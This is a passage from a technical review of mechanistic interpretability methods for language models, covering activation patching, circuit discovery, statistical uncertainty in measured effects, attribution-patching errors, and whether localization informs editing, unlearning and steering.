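Only steps 2 to 5 come from the definition of WISE, and even there the gradient is approximate. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues describe the treatment of the gradients in step 7 as an engineering choice. They rescale each step's gradients to a comparable size and cap any one step's contribution at three times the head's typical value, because a head's gradient can be large only because of the other heads drawn with it. The rule for moving to smaller sets requires, among other things, that the top heads overlap by about 90% from one step to the next. The algorithm never estimates WISE, and no theorem connects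 the final ranking to it. In a comparison on the IOI task, the learned ranking agreed best with ordinary single-head NIE when no witnesses were pinned.

### Results on three models

The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and tracking which object is in which box. They used three measures:

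- **Faithfulness** is the share of performance that remains after patching every head outside the circuit.
- **Necessity** is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching all heads.
- **Task specificity** is necessity, capped at 1, minus the average damage to the other tasks.

Necessity can exceed 1, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that it does for the IOI circuit, so the scores below cap each measure at 1. Each score is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones, and then over the 15 combinations of model and task. EAP is a gradient approximation to patching, and Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

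| Method | Faithfulness | Necessity | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| NIE of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as patching each head separately and ranking the heads by their NIE. The top row looks better partly because the experimenters tried between 24 and 76 settings for each combination and kept the one with the highest score on the measure in question. The comparison with Matryoshka Attribution also depends on the measure, since JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, the same intervention used to measure necessity.

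The evidence is stronger for training on sets than for pinning witnesses. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three measures on every model, compared with training on single heads throughout. None of the three standard settings pins any witnesses. Pinning all witnesses lowered every measure on GPT-2 and Llama, perhaps because it also blocks the routes through which early heads normally act. On Qwen3 it improved task specificity but lowered the other two measures, and the most specific circuits for all five Qwen3 tasks came from settings with witnesses. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues have not yet explained when witnesses help.

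JuntaLearner's clearest practical gain is speed on large models. The compute it needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching every head.

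### What single-component patching leaves untested

A ranking of heads, however good, doesn't predict what happens when two heads change together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan examine which predictions about such joint changes a patching experiment can test. They determine this from the internal states the experiment reaches, before looking at the outputs.

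Take two components, A and B, where A feeds B, and describe their outputs by the numbers a and b. Suppose both are 0 in the clean run and that B always recomputes to b = a. Patching A alone reaches only states on the line b = a. Patching B alone leaves A at its clean value and reaches only states with a = 0. Now compare two hypotheses about the outcome:

Y = a + b, and

Y = a + b + 5a(b − a).

The extra term is zero on both lines, so the hypotheses agree on every experiment that patches only one component. Kadu and colleagues use "blind space" for the set of differences that an experiment cannot detect. Joint patching, which sets both components at once, can reach the states where the hypotheses disagree. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

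The size of the blind space depends on which hypotheses the researcher is willing to consider. A cubic polynomial in a and b has ten coefficients, for 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. The two lines therefore fix 4 + 4 coefficients, minus one because they cross at the clean state, which makes seven. The other three dimensions, or 30%, stay untested. With k components and straight-line connections, patching one at a time fixes 1 + 3k dimensions:

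| Components | Dimensions of the cubic hypotheses | Fixed by single patches | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Jointly patching every combination of four different values per component determines all the possible interactions. This requires 16 states for two components and 1,024 for five. The percentages are shares of possible interactions, so they don't indicate how many interactions a real model has or how large they are.

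The kind of connection also affects which interactions can go undetected. A polynomial that is zero along a curve must contain the curve's equation as a factor, and the line a = 0 adds another factor of degree 1. A straight line has an equation of degree 1, so interactions of degree 2 can go undetected. For the normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analysed, the curve has degree 4, so only interactions of degree 5 or more can go undetected. A softmax curve satisfies no polynomial equation, so no polynomial interaction can go undetected.

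Real activations scatter around these curves. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, no cubic difference was completely undetectable by single-component patching, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger, in mean square, on jointly patched states than on singly patched ones. The researchers did this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts.

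They also found that the comparison between the two designs depends on the range of patch values. When both designs used the same range, nine of the 185 runs seemed to contain a difference that joint patching tested less well than single patching. The initial count was 105 because the single patches had extended past the clean and counterfactual values by half the distance between them, while the joint patches had stayed within the natural range.

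### The transport contrast

To find out whether an effect measured in one context carries over to another, Kadu and colleagues run the missing experiments. Let Y(u, v) be the outcome when A has output u and B has output v, with 0 for the clean output. The four-point transport contrast is

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

This contrast is the change in B's effect when A moves from its clean output to u. Under the second hypothesis above, setting B to 1 raises Y by 1 when A is clean and by 6 (from −4 to 2) when A is set to 1, so T(1, 1) = 5. Under the first hypothesis, T is always 0. The experimenter sets B's output in all four runs, so B never recomputes, unlike in the cross-interaction between two ablated heads.

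They measured T on one connection in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, from four S-inhibition heads to three name movers. Each of 31 usable runs covered 256 joint states. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 0.00709 logits (root mean square), or 2.62% of its typical size. Some states deviated more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. A researcher who reused the name mover's effect after changing the S-inhibition head would therefore be only slightly wrong on average.

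The researchers could not have learned this by fitting a curve to the single patches. When they fitted a cubic, its median error in predicting T was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, in at least seven templates. It did so in all eight. Neither limit was very strict. The first was more than ten times the original result. The second was about 6.5% of the typical effect, because exaggerated values widen the full range.

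Kadu and colleagues nevertheless call the finding exploratory. They chose the original analysis and both limits after seeing data. The registered plan also required a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but only 111 of the 268 control runs gave a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise, too few for the comparison to count. Under the plan, one unresolved criterion kept the whole result exploratory.

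S-inhibition heads mainly change what the name movers write, but the experiment holds that output fixed. It therefore tests only how the rest of the model combines the two outputs, so the small contrast doesn't mean that the two kinds of head act independently.

### Compensation without a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, let the downstream component recompute. They studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the effect on the verdict, and set them to points between their values on the true and false versions of a statement. The dose λ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the swapped value. The contribution of a downstream unit followed

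E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 after a full swap. The unit already counteracts the important neuron in the intact model, and this effect shrinks in proportion to the neuron's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

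Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all as counterweights. This fits the behavior of the negative name mover L10H7, which normally harms the answer but helps it when the name movers are gone. A backup that switches on would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91), which counts against a sharp switch, though other smooth curves might fit too. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

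The weights partly predict the size of a slope. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the important neuron writes tend to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Researchers could use this alignment to choose which pairs to patch together, but it doesn't show whether one component opposes or reinforces the other.

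## How certain are the measured effects?

Most effects in the experiments so far are averages over a limited set of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 pairs of sentences for indirect object identification (IOI), but a researcher who says that a head matters for this task is making a claim about all such sentences. The measured average therefore estimates the average over a larger population, and another sample would give a slightly different number.

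### From a sample of prompts to a population

If a researcher draws n pairs of prompts independently, and the effect has standard deviation s across pairs, the standard error of the average effect is s/√n. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.5/10 = 0.05. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured average of 0.3 gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.4. If many researchers repeated the experiment with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the population average. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many pairs, or 400.

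Prompts are often not independent, because researchers generate them from a few templates. Suppose the 100 pairs come from ten templates with ten pairs each, and the effects of two pairs from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 0.12. One way to account for this correlation is a cluster bootstrap, which *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses. An ordinary bootstrap creates new datasets by drawing items from the original one with replacement, and measures how much the result varies between them. A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole groups of related items, such as all the pairs from one template.

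The researcher also has to say which population the average describes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a pair of prompts only if the model answers both correctly, so its averages describe only those pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* asks researchers to state two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. If an experimenter swaps each of several variables with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the average describes much more severe interventions.

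The same paper gives intervals that don't rely on a normal approximation. For a score between 0 and 1, the average of n tests is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the population average with probability at least 1 − δ. A 95% interval of ±0.05 therefore takes 738 tests. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this by dividing the 5% among all possible stopping points. In its simplest form, this widens the interval after 738 tests to about ±0.11. A version that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

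These guarantees require a bounded score, so for activation patching the paper sets any recovered share of the effect below 0 to 0 and any share above 1 to 1. The average therefore counts harm as no effect. A head that always harms the answer scores 0, and a head that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half gets a positive score.

### Testing many heads at once

Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any average effect on a task, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level. About 7 heads (0.05 × 144) will appear to matter. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.9%.

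The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A head counts as having an effect only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the head had no effect, is below 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. However, with a standard error of 0.05, the measured effect has to exceed about 0.18 instead of 0.10, so the researcher will miss more of the heads with weaker effects.

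The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/144, and accepts the first k heads. If 20 heads qualify, the weakest can have a p-value as high as 0.0069. On average, no more than 5% of accepted heads are false, which is guaranteed when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive dependence.

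In the vision-language study, the experimenters increased their sample from 50 to 100 pairs and tested whether the largest effects had changed. Of 119 tests, five had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same statistical dependencies but no extra information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. The method keeps the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies to at most 10%, but the share in any one study can be higher. The paper therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that researchers could report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false.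 A discovery also means only that the feature predicts the label, not that the model uses it.

An effect can remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and still be too small to matter. Few heads have an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost all of them would pass even a Bonferroni-corrected test. A confidence interval is more useful because it also shows the effect's size, which distinguishes a precisely measured effect of 0.01 from one of 1.

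### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Researchers usually rank the heads and then report the effects of the highest-ranked ones. If they use the same prompts for both steps, the reported effects will tend to be too large. For example, if 144 heads all have a true average effect of zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.13. Its ordinary 95% interval, from 0.03 to 0.23, excludes zero, even though the head's effect would average zero on new prompts.

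*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model's activations separate 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, using the direction that separates those same pairs best. For harmful content in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 8.37, which is above its entire 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The paper attributes this to choosing the direction on the same sample used for scoring.

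The simplest remedy is to hold out some prompts for testing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts each circuit from 1,000 examples and measures the damage from ablating it on 200 others. Another is to repeat the whole selection on every bootstrap dataset. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* doesn't do this, and it states that its intervals hold for the heads already selected, so they don't include uncertainty about whether another sample would have led to different heads.

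### Estimating effects from gradients

Measuring every component exactly takes at least one extra run per component and prompt, so researchers often use attribution patching, which approximates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the outcome:

estimated change in Y = ∇Y · (M(a') − M(a)).

The gradient ∇Y measures how fast Y changes as M starts to move from its clean value. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust weights, computes the gradients for all components.

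This works well if the outcome is nearly linear in the mediator. But in the earlier example with Y = (M − 5)², patching M from 0 to 10 leaves Y at 25. The slope at M = 0 is 2 × (0 − 5) = −10, so attribution patching predicts a change of −10 × 10 = −100, which would take Y to −75, even though Y can never be negative.

Adding the curvature repairs this example. The second derivative of Y is 2, which contributes ½ × 2 × 10² = 100 and brings the estimate to 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same correction to language models. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, the extra term is

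½ δᵀHδ,

which takes one more backward pass. It depends on how all the later layers respond to the patch. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron itself gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, ordinary attribution patching had errors between 7% and 69%. These are five of the combinations:

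| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | With curvature, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The single-step correction overshoots in Pythia-410M because the patch moves the activation too far for one quadratic curve to fit. Splitting the path into five steps fixes this but hardly helps with factual recall.

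Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example above, it is 100/100 = 1. In Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors over 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One success was L4H11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, which ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

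The gradient approximation can also fail when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token. A small change then hardly affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the head. *AtP* (2024) addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only what follows. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the effects of patching connections between components, and found that the approximate scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact ones.

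More prompts don't necessarily reduce these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign on every prompt. If the estimates for a head are too low by 0.2 on average, 10,000 prompts will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The remedy is to measure a few prompts exactly and use them to correct the rest:

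corrected average = average estimate + average of (exact − estimate) on the measured prompts.

The correction works because errors often vary less than effects. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors only 0.1, 25 exact measurements have a standard error of 0.1 when used alone but contribute only 0.02 when used as a correction. On factual recall, the learned corrections reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79%. Averaging the same exact measurements directly was 6 to 15 times worse. Calibration takes extra computation, and Zhang and colleagues project that it saves computation overall only after a few thousand prompts.

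### How much circuits change from sample to sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a whole circuit as an estimate. They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, on IOI and on the Greater-Than task about years. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

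The averages can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. Circuits are more fragile because a small change in a connection's score can move it across the cutoff for inclusion.

To measure this, they created 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task and used each dataset to search for a circuit. The search used a variant of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. They repeated it with new datasets from the same generator and with paraphrased prompts. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

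| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
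| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested | 0.75 |

Bootstrap resampling gave the lowest average overlap of the three, at 0.56. But several of these circuits were very small. The perfect score for GPT-2 small comes from a circuit with a single connection. The IOI circuits in the Llama models often had about seven connections, and two circuits of that size that differ in one connection have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75. Many of the circuits also reproduced the model poorly, so their instability may reflect the search more than the model. The comparison between columns is also uncertain. On IOI, the error in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrap data but 0.15 with new datasets, a larger gap than resampling alone would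 normally cause.

Méloux and colleagues found the lowest overlaps when they changed the settings of the search. Across seven configurations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lowest overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. One configuration produced the typical circuit itself, and the other six had an average overlap with it of about 0.31 on each task, close to the 0.33 and 0.34 between bootstrap circuits. The choice of settings therefore causes at least as much instability as the sample of prompts, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the instability that comes from the settings.

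Circuits found with different settings also showed some agreement. Of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, only 464 appeared in at least one of 330 such circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the single-connection circuit in the table meets this standard.

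### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A stable circuit could still be wrong, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether published circuits have the properties that researchers attribute to them. Three of their tests start from an ideal as the null hypothesis:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit outperforms the full model on about half of the inputs, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
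- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score is unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a randomly added connection does, at least 90% of the time.

A circuit passes if the data don't reject the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four found in trained models. Of those four, the induction circuit comes from a two-layer model and continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model and predicts variable names in Python documentation.

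| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix does not. It reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections can be distinguished from random ones. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%.

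A pass is weak evidence because a small sample makes passing easier. With five prompts, even a circuit that never beat the model would pass the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.09. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. They also use the Bonferroni correction for minimality, which favours the circuit by making redundant connections harder to detect. A safer design would use the null hypothesis that the circuit differs from the model by more than the tolerance, so that a circuit could pass only with enough data.

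Two further tests do require evidence in the circuit's favor, by comparing it with 100 random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. In the necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. For all but the docstring circuit, it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model.

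These results rule out luck as the explanation for the circuits' performance, but they don't show that the circuits are complete or free of unnecessary parts. About half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on how well the circuits reproduced the model's behavior.

### Random networks and other tasks as controls

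In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for testing many regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Several of the model's activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

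Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but not necessarily the probe result. A random network still transforms its input, so its activations can preserve information about the words. If a probe scores 70% on a trained model and 68% on a random one, the 70% may be far above chance in a statistical test, but training accounts for only two points of it.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If a trained network scores higher than each of 19 random ones, the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained model, which tests a narrower claim about where or when the mechanism appears. Vig et al. and Sutter et al. both used random networks as controls.

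The paper calls this random-network control a low bar. Besides sampling error, it distinguishes three problems. An explanation may fit badly, several explanations may fit equally well, or a measurement may capture something other than what the researcher claims. The control helps mainly with the last problem, for example when a researcher claims that the model computes information that is already in the input.

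A claim that a circuit is specific to one task should be tested against a circuit for another task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes this comparison for six tasks and five models. It finds a circuit for each example, then combines the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. In the median case, the combined circuit contains 88.6% of the components in an example's own circuit, and ablating it usually does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition.

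But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which seem to be useful for almost every task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but the combined circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons in an example's own circuit.

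The contents of a circuit also depended more on the search method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An engineer who disables a component-level circuit to remove one ability should therefore expect to damage others.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Circuits that share few connections can still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were in the training data and repeating each search three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in their connections, but they worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits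 shared were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance.

They suggest that the search algorithm must select among redundant connections, and that small differences in the data determine which ones it selects. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two. On the copying task, the tests would reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The result also depends on testing the exact connections found. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, a common practice, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

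Conversely, one circuit can contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on the box questions. The two tasks therefore rely on different components, which the good score on the mixture did not show.

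They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two or three people. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other's variant, after allowing for sampling error. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. The median overlap between circuits was 0.54 when both worked, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing, so researchers need to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

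A researcher can also avoid the cutoff by comparing the scores of all connections. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this in Gemma-2-2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Grouping problems with rank correlations of at least 0.6 gave about five families, but a threshold of 0.4 gave only one, so the number of mechanisms identified depends on the threshold. Accuracy provides independent evidence that some of the differences matter. Problems with the longer number first and those with the longer number second fell into different families, and swapping the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

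## Which interventions that change behaviour come with a proof, and of what?

An engineer who has measured an indirect effect may want to use it to decide where to change the model. Dobriban assumes that this works when describing some mediators as promising targets for intervention. Researchers have tested the assumption mainly by editing facts. Separately, they have proved several theorems about steering, most of which hold wherever the engineer intervenes.

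### Does a large effect mark a good place to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and restores the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The resulting recovery in the correct answer's probability is a pure indirect effect. They then edited each fact with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

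Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME nearly always succeeds. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. However, this also means that ROME could edit facts at layers where tracing showed little sign of them. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing predicted success better when they made the edit more like tracing, by training the model to recover the correct answer from a noised subject, but the choice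 of layer was still a much better predictor.

An indirect effect covers only one value of the mediator, but an edit can set the mediator to any value, including one that the model never produces. An edit can therefore succeed at a place in the model that normally plays no part in the behaviour.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, more truthful. They chose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well, and both came close to the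 results of training the whole model. Of 24 heads tested singly, five worked as well, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

These edits were not fully local, because each one acts through the chosen heads but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch also chose the heads by probing rather than patching, so their experiment doesn't directly test indirect effects. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) similarly reports null results from pushing activations along the direction that a probe reads.

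### When the right location does help

Later results are more mixed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the layers where patching restored the most performance overlapped substantially with the best layers for steering. This need not contradict Hase and colleagues' result, because patching and steering both change activations, whereas ROME changes weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that an important activation doesn't show that the module's own weights implement the ability, since the module may only pass on what earlier ones computed.

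*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of training corrections into AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only the layers identified by patching used 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. This local training did slightly worse on the paper's burden score (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better), but it preserved more of the model's existing abilities. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting when local editing would succeed in other model families, and both rules failed.

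The best evidence that location matters comes from unlearning, in which engineers try to remove knowledge from a model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, questioned whether changing only selected parameters helps. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a piece of knowledge, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted invented people's personal details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

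Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the right weights, it removed the details and resisted the attacks. The benefit of targeting the right weights could be smaller for knowledge that a model learns in the usual way, because that knowledge may not be confined to a fixed set of weights.

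### Steering as the smallest shift between two averages

The most common steering vector is the difference between two average activations. If μ₁ is the average for toxic text and μ₀ the average for other text, steering changes the activation h of a toxic text to

h + (μ₀ − μ₁).

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proved that adding μ₀ − μ₁ to every toxic activation is the smallest affine change that gives toxic activations the same average as the others. An affine map multiplies h by a matrix and adds a vector, and the size of a change is its average squared length. Any map that matches the averages must move the toxic activations by μ₀ − μ₁ on average. If the moves differ between activations, their average squared length exceeds the squared length of the average move, and it reaches that minimum only when every activation moves by the same vector.

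For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and half of all texts are toxic. The coordinate y has nothing to do with toxicity and has mean 0 and variance 1. The other coordinate is

x = t + y + e,

where t is 1 for toxic text and −1 for other text, and e is independent noise with variance 1. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so steering adds (−2, 0) to each toxic activation. An activation of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1).

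Singh and colleagues connect this to a 2023 theorem by Belrose and colleagues. When two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can predict the group better than one that ignores the activation and always makes the same prediction. So after steering, a linear classifier can't distinguish the toxic activations from the others.

This guarantee requires the engineer to know which texts are toxic, because the map changes only the activations of those texts. In practice, engineers often add the vector to every activation. Both averages then move by (−2, 0), so the gap between them doesn't change. The vector may still make the output less toxic, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

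### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes the difference without needing to know the group of each new text. Belrose and colleagues' method, LEACE, finds the affine map that equalises the two averages while changing all the activations as little as possible. If d = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the map for a concept with two groups is

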